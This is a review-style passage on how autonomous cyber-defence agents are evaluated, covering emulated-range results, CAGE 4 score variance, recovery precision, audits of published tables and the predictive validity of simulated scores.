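The researchers built the table from a week of alerts recorded while Lore and the simulated users were active. They included most of the alerts, whatever the cause, because they cared more about catching attacks than about avoiding false alarms. Some of the false reports therefore come from the translation, and a stricter table would produce fewer. They also acknowledge that the table is biased because they knew which alerts their attacker tended to trigger. A different attacker might trigger alerts that the table leaves out.

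The defender can respond only by powering off a machine or blocking traffic between it and the other subnets. It cannot undo either action, so a mistake lasts until the end of the episode. It also cannot rebuild a machine, so the study does not test CAGE's Restore action.

### The cost function

An outside party that had helped to design the network rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost of a step is the sum of

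- C + I for every machine on which the attacker has run commands with elevated rights
- A for every machine the defender has powered off
- A / 2 for every machine it has blocked.

The return is minus the sum of these penalties over the episode. The table gives the penalty per step for some of the machines.

| Machine | Compromised | Powered off | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client (office computer) | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
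| Payroll server | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Mail server | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| File server | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These weights favour availability. Powering off the file server carries the same penalty as leaving it to the attacker. Shutting down a client is worthwhile only if it is more than 71% likely to be compromised, unless the shutdown also stops the attack from spreading. Two hours contain 240 steps of 30 seconds, so powering off one healthy client at the start loses 5 × 240 = 1,200 points.

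### Results

The table shows average total returns, where a number closer to zero is better.

| Defender | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, users | Guided, no users | Guided, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained agent | −7,779 | −8,597 | −3,214 | −5,812 |
| Idle defender | −11,020 | −10,875 | −2,904 | −2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | −11,586 | −12,157 | −4,721 | −9,525 |
| Noise-free agent | −12,422 | −14,270 | −6,307 | −13,205 |
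| People | Not tested | −2,875 | Not tested | −2,956 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender, with or without users. Against the exploratory attacker, only the noise-trained agent beat doing nothing. The noise-trained agent was more efficient overall than the hand-written rule, but the noise-free agent did worse than the rule in all four conditions. Nyberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their reinforcement learning agents were more efficient overall than the rule.

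The size of the noise-trained agent's lead over doing nothing is also very uncertain. Against the exploratory attacker with users, it led by 2,278 points, but its returns had a standard deviation of 4,745. Each type of agent played about 30 episodes, or seven or eight per condition if they were evenly spread, so the standard error of the agent's average return is about 1,700 points. The agent also led when there were no users, so the advantage is probably real.

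Which defender is best also depends on how often each attacker appears. With users present and both attackers equally common, the noise-trained agent would average about −7,200 and the idle defender about −6,900. The agent would have the higher average only if the exploratory attacker appeared in more than about 56% of episodes.

### How users' alerts led to shutdowns

Splitting the returns into the two kinds of cost shows where the automated defenders lost their points. These are the averages with users present.

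| Defender | Exploratory: attack cost | Exploratory: defence cost | Guided: attack cost | Guided: defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained agent | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| Idle defender | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Hand-written rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Noise-free agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

All the automated defenders that acted were good at stopping the attacker, but they lost because their own actions disrupted the network. Against the exploratory attacker, the noise-free agent's defensive actions were penalised as heavily as keeping ten of the 16 clients switched off for the whole two hours. The guided attacker does only 2,883 points of damage if nobody stops it, less than the penalty for powering off three clients from the start, so even a defender that stops it completely has little room for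 mistakes.

Users made this worse because their ordinary work raised alerts, and the defenders responded with shutdowns and blocks. Adding users to the guided attacker's episodes raised defence costs from 1,541 to 4,157 for the noise-trained agent, from 3,790 to 8,046 for the rule and from 5,491 to 11,770 for the noise-free agent. Attack costs also rose for the rule and the noise-free agent, perhaps because Lore had more time to act while they dealt with false alerts. Adding users had less effect against the exploratory attacker, probably because its own scans had already provoked similar responses.

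Training with noise made the agent wait more often, in 94% of its decisions, compared with 88% for the rule and 85% for the noise-free agent. Waiting more lowered its defence cost in every condition, but it also let Lore into the client subnet in some episodes, which helps to explain why its returns varied so widely. The range's false-report rate with users was 3.3%, more than three times the rate in training. An obvious next experiment would be to train the agent at the measured rate, or with the regular patterns of false alerts that users produce.

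All 134 episodes also included an active attacker, so if the target network has no active attacker on most days, these results probably overstate how well the automated defenders would perform there.

### The five people

Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job, with simulated users present. Two faced the exploratory attacker and scored −2,617 and −3,133, far better than the average of any automated defender. The three who faced the guided attacker scored −2,372, −2,999 and −3,497, and only the first of these scores beat the idle defender's average.

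Against the exploratory attacker, the people kept the attack cost about as low as the noise-free agent did, with less than a tenth of its defence cost. Selective defence was therefore possible with the monitoring tools and two commands available. But the people had the Wazuh dashboard, while the agents received only attack steps from the translation table. Some of the gap may come from this difference in information rather than from how well each side used it. Giving people the translated steps, or giving an agent the original alerts, would help separate these effects. With only two or three people per attacker, the study also had too few people to show how much a typical analyst's score varies.

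### Changing the weight of an attack

Since the cost weights favour availability, an organisation that worries more about stolen data might prefer a different defender. Nyberg and colleagues explored this with the formula

R(α) = (1 − α) × Rₐ + α × R_d

where Rₐ is the part of the return due to the attack, R_d is the part due to the defence, and α runs from 0 to 1. They describe α = 0 as the case where only availability matters, and α = 1 as the case where it does not matter at all. The formula gives the reverse, because at α = 0 only the attack cost remains.

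The separate costs in their results table avoid this problem. Suppose that every point of attack cost counts m times as much as before. If a defender has attack cost a and defence cost d, and the idle defender has attack cost n, they draw level when

m × a + d = m × n, or m = d / (n − a)

For the noise-trained agent against the exploratory attacker with users present, m = 5,565 / (10,875 − 3,032) ≈ 0.71, so the agent would still match the idle defender if attacks counted 29% less. The table gives m for each defender with users present.

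| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| Noise-trained agent | 0.71 | 3.39 |
| Hand-written rule | 1.15 | 5.73 |
| Noise-free agent | 1.37 | 8.13 |

Against the guided attacker, an organisation would have to give attacks more than three times as much weight before the best automated defender became worth using. Nyberg and colleagues put the necessary increase at roughly 30%. That is close to the 25% needed for the noise-trained agent without users, but far too low once users are present.

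### Faults on the range

Emulated networks also have hidden assumptions and errors, and Nyberg and colleagues list many of theirs. A fault in Lore left it largely harmless for a number of rounds. The researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until they ran the idle defender and found that doing nothing worked very well. After that, they started each day by running Lore against an undefended network to confirm that it could still attack.

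Several other faults altered what the defenders could see or do:

- The first version of the blocking command also cut a machine off from the monitoring subnet, so the defender stopped receiving alerts from it.
- Simulated users could originally switch machines back on, which undid the defender's shutdowns. The researchers disabled this, although real employees might do the same.
- A planned command to remove user accounts broke machines, because Lore usually took over the root account.
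- The log server where Lore starts should have had monitoring software. It was missing by mistake, so the defender could never fully evict Lore, although it could in the simulator.
- One kind of attack step, an attempt to reach other subnets, never registered during the evaluation. The defender missed every instance of it.

The last two are unintended differences between training and testing. They may have lowered the trained agents' returns, but the study doesn't measure by how much. Anyone planning such a test can reuse the daily check on the attacker, and can check the sensors similarly by carrying out each attack step once and confirming that it appears in the defender's observation.

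### Smaller emulated networks

The other emulated evaluations that Nyberg and colleagues found all used fewer than ten hosts:

- Iturbe and colleagues had four hosts and a digital measurement system, with 13 kinds of defensive action. They trained their agents directly on the virtual machines, so they had no simulator to transfer from.
- Anh Tuan Le and colleagues, and later Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, used five emulated hosts and an observation that listed which attack steps had occurred and which defences were active.
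- Hughes, McLaughlin and Sezer had four hosts, scripted attacks and seven kinds of action. Reaney, McLaughlin and Grant took almost the same approach with a different network and attack.

These studies show that reinforcement learning can work with real software, and that training without a simulator is possible when the network is small. They are less useful for the main problem in ADS-24. Iturbe and colleagues, for example, used a network with no users besides the attacker and did not mention false alerts. All these defenders are also built for a fixed set of machines, so adding a machine would mean retraining. The last two teams add up alerts across the network, which makes the defender's input smaller but hides where the alerts came from.

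### From PrimAITE to PalisAIDE

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), a four-year project funded by Dstl, tried to move a defender from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, the programme's most realistic environment. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the development of defenders, and the defence company QinetiQ evaluated them. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) describes PalisAIDE as a full virtual cyber range on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

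According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, three firms trained agents in PrimAITE, and the best agent moved on to PalisAIDE. Both environments represented a military communications network with two types of attacker and a range of users. QinetiQ measured how well the agent let users meet four mission objectives, which is closer to what an organisation cares about than a count of compromised hosts. It compared the network's performance with and without attacks. It also checked whether the agent did harm when there was no attack, which the ADS-24 study did not test.

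QinetiQ reports that the comparison revealed gaps in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make agents more robust. Its account gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much performance the agent lost when it was transferred. QinetiQ was independent of the firms that trained the agents, but it had built both environments. Hicks and colleagues cite Short, who reports that the transfer had some success but was a significant engineering challenge.

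The programme's other projects give a better idea of the work involved. Frazer-Nash reports that QinetiQ wrote software wrappers that let the same agent connect to PrimAITE or PalisAIDE with little extra effort. Translating the format of an alert doesn't make a real sensor as reliable as a simulated one, however. In another project, the consultancy BMT put trained agents on Dstl's stand-in for a warship's control system. Dstl had to write software to connect the agents to the equipment, and much of the work had to be done on site because of its security classification.

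In a smaller project, a team tried to remotely find and repair vulnerabilities on virtual machines. The scanner missed several flaws the team had planted, and the team ran out of time before completing the repairs. A simulator in which every scan and patch succeeds would have hidden both problems.

Designing the simulator around tools that the defender will later use can reduce such surprises. Frazer-Nash (2024) describes CAESAR, an environment with both a simulator and an emulator, whose actions and observations are based on real security products. Its defenders act through Elastic's security software, and its attackers use Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating intrusions. This narrows the modelling gap from the start, but the designers still have to estimate how often those tools fail.

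### Moving attack agents between simulators

A successful test on one network also doesn't show whether the defender would work on another. *ARENA* (2026) proposes an architecture for measuring this by keeping the attacker the same and changing the environment. Researchers can study part of the problem with fewer resources by moving a policy from one simulator to another, as Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) did with attacker policies in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*.

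Attack agents trained in Cyberwheel were run without further training in NetSecGame, a simulator from the Czech Technical University in Prague. The two simulators represent hosts and actions differently, so the agents needed a translator. The hand-written version describes each host by the stage the attack has reached there, such as discovery or exploitation. The agent chooses which host to advance on, and the translator turns this choice into a command that NetSecGame accepts. A second version adds a neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators look alike.

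| Attack agent | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not reported | 0.2% |
| No proper translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and neural network | 60.5% | 45.2% |

With the hand-written translator, an agent that won almost every episode in the simulator it was trained in won fewer than half in NetSecGame. A researcher who saw only the first score would badly overestimate the second. Some of the drop may be due to NetSecGame's harder task rather than to transfer. Saika and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained in NetSecGame does there, a comparison that would show how much of the drop was avoidable.

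The paper credits the neural network with reducing the gap between the two win rates by 70%, from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. But the gap shrank because the agent's win rate fell sharply in its training environment. Its win rate in NetSecGame, the new environment, also fell slightly. A small gap therefore indicates good transfer only if the agent also does well in the new environment.

The neural network did matter in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from Cyberwheel. An agent with only the hand-written translator captured no machines, while random actions captured 2.6 on average. With the neural network, the agent captured the required eight in all 20 episodes. Without the network, the same position in the list of observations could mean something different in each simulator, even though the list had the right length.

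The evidence from emulation is weaker. Saika and colleagues compared the proportions of five action types used by transferred agents with those used by an agent run on the emulator. On their measure, where zero means identical proportions, the transferred agents scored 0.087 and 0.085, while an agent without the transfer method scored 0.111. Similar proportions don't guarantee similar results, since an attacker could use the right mixture of actions in the wrong order or against the wrong hosts. The researchers leave full emulation for later work and expect problems from mismatched exploit versions, delayed feedback and services that behave unpredictably.

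These results support the general warning that a score in one simulator may not carry over to another, but they are weaker evidence of how far a defender's score would fall. The translator relies on a sequence of steps common to attackers in most simulators. Defenders' actions vary more, from placing decoys to rebuilding machines, and have no such shared order.

An attacker also usually finds out whether its exploit worked. If it failed, the attacker can try again, though this takes time and may trigger an alert. A defender has to infer from unreliable alerts whether there is an intruder at all. On ADS-24, the hardest part of the defender's job was leaving innocent users alone, which no attack agent needs to learn.

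## Deciding whether published scores can be compared

Testing an agent in a second simulator is informative only if scores have a clear meaning in both simulators. Even within CAGE 4, two scores in the same table may come from different kinds of evaluation. In *ACDZero*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a CAGE 4 defender with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in a learned model of the network and favours those that turn out well. They report a score of −150.03, compared with −193.68 for KEEP, and call this a 29.2% improvement.

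The percentage depends on the base. The gap of 43.65 points is 22.5% of KEEP's loss but 29.1% of ACDZero's, so the published figure seems to use the smaller loss. Whether the gap shows that tree search makes a better defender is harder to tell. A reader first has to find out five things about each score:

1. Which trained weights produced it, and whether they are the released ones or a retrained copy.
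2. How the defender chose its actions, which random seeds the evaluation used, and how many episodes it covered.
3. What the researchers scored, and in which scenario.
4. Which attacker the defender faced.
5. Whether any action counts refer to commands or to executed actions.

A difference on any of these points could explain a gap between two scores. If there is no such difference, the reader can ask whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

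### Variation between evaluations

KEEP's neural network gives each action a probability, and the program draws one action according to those probabilities. CAGE 4's evaluation script fixes the environment's random seed, the number that determines its sequence of random events, but not the seed for the defender's draws, so the same weights score differently on the same 100 networks each time. Rice and colleagues evaluated KEEP four times and got −187.32, −196.09, −198.44 and −183.51. The average is −191.34, close to the published −193.68.

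To find the source of this variation, they used a model that splits the score of episode i in evaluation j into three parts:

score(i, j) = m + e(i) + d(i, j)

Here m is the overall average, e(i) is the effect of the network in episode i being easier or harder than usual, and d(i, j) is the effect of the policy's random draws. The standard deviation of e was 21.03 points and that of d was 59.39. Variances add, so the share due to the draws is

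59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 0.889

or 88.9%. This share includes everything that follows from a draw. If the defender restores a different host at tick 10, the attacker and the users also go on to do different things.

The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%, and a few extreme episodes account for much of it. Without the five most variable episodes, the share is 72.0%. H-MARL Expert's share is 83.1%, so KEEP isn't unusual.

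The same two standard deviations give the standard error of a 100-episode mean, which is its typical distance from the long-run average:

√(59.39² + 21.03²) / √100 ≈ 6.3 points

The first two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points. If they vary as much as KEEP, the standard error of the difference is 6.3 × √2, or about 8.9 points, so the leaderboard scores aren't enough to tell which is better. Each entry would need about 1,400 episodes for a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The gap of 50.89 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is far too large to be due to this kind of chance variation.

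Testing both defenders on the same networks helps only a little, because it removes e but leaves d, which is much larger. Counting wins can also mislead. One of KEEP's four evaluation runs beat another in 66 of 100 episodes, which would be significant under a standard test, even though both runs used the same weights.

Scores are easier to compare on CAGE 2's leaderboard than on the CAGE 4 page. The CAGE 2 leaderboard gave the seed and a 95% confidence interval for each entry, based on 1,000 episodes per condition, while the CAGE 4 page gives only one mean per entry.

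### Sampled and greedy actions

A defender can also act greedily, always taking the action with the highest probability. This removes the random draws but can change the score greatly. Rice and colleagues ran the same KEEP weights both ways on the same networks, and the score fell from −187.32 with sampled actions to −552.22 with greedy ones. The difference is about seven times the gap between the two reference defenders.

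They do not explain the fall. A greedy policy may do worse because it makes the same choice whenever it sees the same observation, so it can get stuck on an action that isn't working, while a sampling policy eventually tries something else. Whatever the cause, an organisation that switched KEEP to greedy actions to make it more predictable would get a much worse defender.

The leaderboard doesn't list which mode each entry used. KEEP's entry must have sampled, since its published score is close to the sampled result and far from the greedy one. ACDZero's evaluation settings are almost greedy. If its search has tried one action twice as often as another, the agent is about 1,000 times as likely to pick the first. It's fair for each defender to use the mode that suits it, but a reader who wants to reproduce either score needs to know which mode was used.

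### Variation between training runs

Repeating an evaluation shows how much the score varies for one set of weights. Training again from a different seed produces new weights, and scores can vary much more between training runs.

Before retraining KEEP, Rice and colleagues had to repair its released training program. The program gives all 25 of its environments the same seed and reuses the same starting copies at every update, so every training episode begins with the same network layout. It also never seeds the processes that choose the actions, so nobody can repeat a run exactly. A separate fault makes the learner read only the first five of the 25 episodes in each update, so KEEP learns from only five million of the 25 million steps generated over 2,000 updates.

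Rice and colleagues continued three of their training runs with the busy check to 2,000 updates, where KEEP's performance is supposed to level off. In these runs the seeding was fixed, but the learner still read five episodes per update. The last row averages four evaluations of each run, and the other rows show one evaluation per run.

| Updates | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −482.58 | −354.73 | −423.98 |
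| 800 | −336.11 | −341.08 | −399.40 |
| 1,200 | −371.37 | −286.33 | −360.14 |
| 1,600 | −360.36 | −223.98 | −221.64 |
| 2,000 | −316.72 | −218.71 | −189.97 |

The final scores span 126.7 points, more than twice the gap between the reference defenders. Run C was the worst of the three at 800 updates and the best at the end, so stopping early could have reversed the ranking. Runs A and C were still improving at 2,000 updates, and longer training might narrow the spread.

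Only Run C matched the released weights. KEEP's repository doesn't record how long its developers trained those weights or how they selected them, and the training program as shipped builds a slightly smaller network. If the developers released the best of several runs, most people who retrain KEEP should expect a worse score.

The faults had mixed effects. In one run, training on a single layout gave a final score 70.4 points lower than training on fresh layouts, although it had scored higher at all four earlier comparisons. With the total number of episodes read held equal, letting the learner read all 25 episodes raised the final score by about 62 points with one seed and made no clear difference with another.

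ACDZero's lead of 43.65 points is about five times the standard error of the difference, even if its scores vary as much as KEEP's, so a lucky evaluation is unlikely to explain it. A lucky training run is much more plausible, because the lead is only a third of the spread between three runs of the same method. Fewer Restores could also explain the lead, since the Restore charge makes up 77.46 points of KEEP's loss, but Li and colleagues do not report how often either defender restores. They would need those counts and several training runs of both defenders to credit tree search with the improvement.

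### Recovery precision

Because a total score hides what a defender does, some papers also report recovery precision, the share of recovery actions (Restores and Removes) aimed at compromised hosts:

precision = correct recoveries / all recoveries

Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) use recovery precision to distinguish between defenders with similar rewards. They check each recovery against the simulator's true state at the previous step, and report a precision of 73% for H-MARL Expert, which they developed.

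A recovery can also count as correct if the host appeared in an earlier alert and the defender hasn't dealt with it since. Rice and colleagues scored KEEP's actions both ways.

| KEEP's action | Host was compromised | Host had a remembered alert |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | 45.6% | 71.6% |
| Remove | 24.1% | 53.9% |

Suppose a user sets off a false alert on a healthy workstation at tick 40, and the defender restores the workstation at tick 300. The Restore is wrong if scored against the true state but correct if scored against the remembered alert. The first score shows whether the defender hit an intruder, and the second shows whether it acted on the information it had. The figures for remembered alerts may also be too high, because Rice and colleagues counted entries as evidence even when they only repeated the agent's own last action.

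Judged against the true state, KEEP's Restores are clearly better than random, since only 18.9% of the hosts it could restore were compromised at a typical moment. Its Removes are not much better than random. By Singh and colleagues' definition, its Restores and Removes together have a precision of at most 33.3%, less than half of H-MARL Expert's 73%. Different programs measured the two defenders, so the comparison is approximate, but KEEP may restore twice as often as H-MARL Expert partly because it targets compromised hosts less accurately.

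The timing of the check matters too. Rice and colleagues at first checked each Restore against the state of the network after the Restore had finished. A successful Restore had already removed the intruder by then, so it was counted as a mistake, and KEEP's precision came out below 1%.

Li and colleagues report a precision of 71% for ACDZero and 61% for KEEP without saying what counts as correct. ACDZero's 71% would be far better than the 45.6% that Rice and colleagues measured for KEEP's Restores if Li and colleagues judged correctness by the true state, but no better than KEEP's 71.6% if they judged it by remembered alerts. Their 61% for KEEP matches neither figure, so it doesn't show which standard they used.

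Even a well-defined precision figure should appear with the number of recoveries, because a defender that makes one correct Restore per episode has a precision of 100%, however many intruders it ignores. Precision also doesn't determine the score. In the supervision test without pauses between orders, 65.2% of the Restores that ran were correct, but the same executed actions scored 327 points lower when the script also sent Restores that the simulator dropped.

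### An audit of five results tables

Rice and colleagues checked the CAGE 4 leaderboard and the tables in four papers from 2026 that compare a new defender or attacker with a reference defender. The papers were ACDZero; *TRIDENT*, by Masukawa and colleagues; Qu and colleagues' paper on HC-MARL, a hierarchical team of defenders; and Shaikh and colleagues' test of attackers built on language models. Rice and colleagues looked for the weights, the seeds and spread, what the researchers scored, and the attacker, and found that none of the tables gave all of this information.

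| Table | Weights | Seeds and spread | What was scored | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 leaderboard | Not identified | One mean per entry | The reward returned by each entry's own wrapper | Stock, named in the README and the organisers' paper but not on the leaderboard page |
| Masukawa and colleagues | KEEP retrained; stored settings differ from those in the text | Spread over three runs of 500 episodes | Stated | Several, stated |
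| Li and colleagues | KEEP's score identical to the leaderboard's | Spread over 100 episodes | Precision undefined, no Restore counts | Stock, stated |
| Qu and colleagues | Code available only on request | Spread over ten test runs | Seven defenders, where CAGE 4 has five | Stock, named among the limitations |
| Shaikh and colleagues | H-MARL weights not identified | 200 episodes, no seeds or spread | Stated, apart from when episodes may end early | Six configurations, stated |

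Some of these omissions could change a ranking. Qu and colleagues report −131.6 and −146.2 for two versions of HC-MARL, alongside −181.62 for H-MARL. The H-MARL score is for H-MARL Meta, a variant whose top-level policy is also learned. H-MARL Expert's published score of −129.53 is better than both HC-MARL scores, although its lead over the first is too small to be meaningful.

HC-MARL's action counts raise a further doubt about whether its scores can be compared. Qu and colleagues list about 232 Restores per episode, and the charge for those alone would take the score below −232. Either their rewards leave out the charge, or the defenders restored much less often in the runs that produced the scores. Rice and colleagues have not asked them which. Readers can do the same arithmetic on any table that gives a score and a count of Restores.

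The ± sign also stands for different quantities in different papers. Masukawa and colleagues report KEEP's score as −202.34 ± 1.42, where 1.42 is the spread between the averages of three long evaluations. Li and colleagues report it as −193.68 ± 21.07, where 21.07 is supposed to be the spread between single episodes. Rice and colleagues measured that spread at 49 to 83 points, so 21.07 is surprisingly small. The same mean and spread also appear in ACDZero's table for a version of the new defender without tree search, and the paper doesn't explain why two different defenders have identical results.

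The leaderboard's script adds up the reward that each entry's wrapper passes on, so a wrapper could alter its entry's score. Rice and colleagues do not report any entry that did this. The organisers' paper on CAGE 4, by Kiely and colleagues, reports results missing from the leaderboard, from tests of the top four teams' best agents against stealthy and aggressive attackers. Papers that cite the leaderboard seldom mention these results, even though a change of attacker can multiply a defender's losses by six.

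None of the five tables counts dropped commands or gives a precision defined by the true state, partly because CAGE 4's logs are poor. But every author knows the weights, seeds, sampling mode and number of episodes, so poor logs are no reason to leave any of them out.

The audit covers one environment and measures two defenders. Other defenders in CAGE 4 may vary more or less than KEEP, and the 6.3-point figure cannot be applied to CAGE 2 or Cyberwheel. Rice and colleagues also left out two CAGE 4 papers from 2025 because neither compares its scores with published ones.

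### Common pitfalls in 66 papers

A broader review suggests that missing information is normal in this field. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They defined 11 pitfalls, and two reviewers checked each paper for all of them. The reviewers initially agreed on 81.5% of the judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict when the evidence was unclear. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. The table shows the pitfalls that most directly affect whether scores can be compared.

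| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% |
| No evidence that training had levelled off | 42.4% | 28.8% |
| Training settings not reported | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Changing conditions, such as new attackers, not handled | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| Source of the improvement unclear | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Learning problem not fully defined | 6.1% | 53.0% |

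HC-MARL's score falls by 242 points to −388.5 without the mask that uses signs of compromise to restrict its defenders' choices. The mask therefore accounts for HC-MARL's whole lead over the other defenders in the table, and the hierarchy's contribution is unknown.

The percentages describe prominent papers across security, including malware and intrusion detection. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous cyber defence, and the review excludes systems with several learning agents, so it covers no CAGE 4 team. McFadden and colleagues also do not publish their verdicts on individual papers, which spares the researchers public criticism but prevents readers from checking the judgements.

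MiniCAGE scores can depend heavily on whether the defender or the attacker moves first. In one set of experiments, 20 defenders trained to move first averaged −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Another 20, trained to move second, fell only from an average of −15.8 to −21.0 when the order changed. Two MiniCAGE scores are therefore not comparable unless both papers state who moves first.

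A similar test with changed attackers shows roughly how much of a drop in score comes from brittleness and how much from a harsher attacker. Defenders trained against B-line averaged −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against Meander, while defenders trained against Meander averaged −61.0 against Meander. About half of the 85-point fall, 43 points, was therefore due to the first group not having trained against Meander.

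McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs per method, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Hicks and colleagues also call for several independent runs, although four people worked on both papers. KEEP's results suggest that five may be too few. The final scores of its three retrained runs have a standard deviation of about 66 points. If two methods each vary that much and have n runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

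66 × √(2 / n)

which is about 42 points for five runs each and 21 for 20. A true difference of 50 points between two methods would be hard to distinguish from chance with five runs, but fairly clear with 20. An estimate from three runs is very uncertain, but it gives researchers a starting point for planning.

### What to publish with a score

Rice and colleagues end with a checklist of five disclosures. The table restates the checklist as instructions and fills it in for their own KEEP result of −191.34.

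| What to state | Example: KEEP |
|---|---|
| The exact weights and code version, and whether the weights are released or retrained | Released weights, identified by file size and a hash (a code calculated from the files' contents); code revision 2afd652d80ce |
| Whether actions are sampled or greedy, all seeds, the number of episodes, and what the spread measures | Sampled; environment seeds 0 to 99; four policy seeds with 100 episodes each; 95% interval for the mean from −202.61 to −180.07 |
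| The scenario and the scoring rule, including what counts as correct in any precision | CAGE 4 as shipped; total reward per episode |
| The attacker, as a limit on what the score shows | Stock attacker |
| Whether counts refer to commands or executed actions, the number of Restores of each kind, and whether the Restore charge applies to every defender | 77.46 Restores sent and 77.1 completed per episode in the first evaluation; charge applies to all |

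Authors who copy a baseline from a leaderboard can't fill in its column, because they don't know how the organisers ran it. For KEEP and H-MARL Expert, they can avoid this by running the released weights themselves, on the same networks and against the same attacker they use to test their new defender.

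## Measuring how well a simulated score predicts real performance

Other researchers can reproduce a score if it is published with its weights, seeds, attacker and action counts, but it may still be useless for predicting how the defender would do on a real network. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which builds on Samuel Messick's theory of test validity, treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. For example, a CAGE 4 score can be good evidence that a defender copes with the stock attacker but very poor evidence that it is ready to defend a hospital's network.

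### Three questions about validity

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which is about evaluating AI agents, distinguishes content, construct and predictive validity. For a cyber-defence score, these become three questions.

A test has **content validity** if it covers the task it is meant to measure. A network defender may work for weeks without an intruder, so a test with an attack in every episode leaves out much of the job. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to find SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip database commands into a web form. One group trained only on forms that accept any input, and the other on a mixture that included forms with input filters. The groups found 88.7% and 88.5% of the flaws, respectively, on unfiltered forms, but only 29.8% and 41.1% on filtered ones. Testing only on unfiltered forms would have greatly overstated what both groups could do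 and hidden what looks like a real difference between them.

**Construct validity** is the extent to which a score reflects the ability it names. When H-MARL Expert ran without its busy check, it defended the network in the same way but lost 146 more points, so part of a CAGE 4 score can reflect something other than defence. A valid score should agree with other measures of the same ability, such as how long the attacker keeps control of each host. It should not depend on unrelated factors, such as whether a program filters out commands the simulator would drop. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

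Predictive validity is how well a simulated score predicts results on a real network. For example, one hand-written rule did best in Nyberg and colleagues' simulator when alerts were perfect, but did worse than doing nothing on their cyber range.

Researchers outside cyber defence often skip such checks too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that a little under half of them came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out part of what it is meant to measure.

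### Comparing two rankings

An organisation choosing a defender mainly needs to know which one is better, so one way to check a test is to see whether it ranks defenders in the same order as a more realistic test. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how well two rankings agree. For n defenders without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a defender's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

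The table ranks the four automated defenders from the cyber range against the exploratory attacker, with users present. One ranking counts only the cost of the attack, and the other adds the cost of the defender's own actions.

| Defender | Attack cost | Rank | Total cost | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free agent | 1,815 | 1 | 14,270 | 4 | 9 |
| Hand-written rule | 2,050 | 2 | 12,157 | 3 | 1 |
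| Noise-trained agent | 3,032 | 3 | 8,597 | 1 | 4 |
| Idle defender | 10,875 | 4 | 10,875 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, and n × (n² − 1) is 4 × 15 = 60, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 18 / 60 = −0.8

A benchmark that counted only the attacker's damage would therefore rank agents in nearly the reverse of the order that matters to an organisation that also cares about downtime.

The choice of attacker matters less here. With the guided attacker, the idle defender has the lowest total cost, the noise-trained agent comes second, and the other two keep their places. The squared differences between the two total-cost rankings add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 / 60 = 0.8.

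Four defenders are too few to draw general conclusions from either number. They can finish in 24 orders, and four of those have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any given ranking, so chance would produce such a value one time in six. Both examples use results from the same emulated network. One compares two measures and the other compares two attackers, but neither compares a simulator with reality.

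### How robotics compares simulation with reality

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made that comparison directly for robots in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They scanned a laboratory room to build a simulated copy, then tested nine navigation programs in both, with 405 runs in each. They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when real results rise in a straight line with simulated ones. The correlation for success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely.

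One cause of the low correlation was the kind of simplification that an audit should find. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the programs had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped on contact. Switching off sliding in the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844 without any retraining. This is encouraging because one correction made a poor test much more informative.

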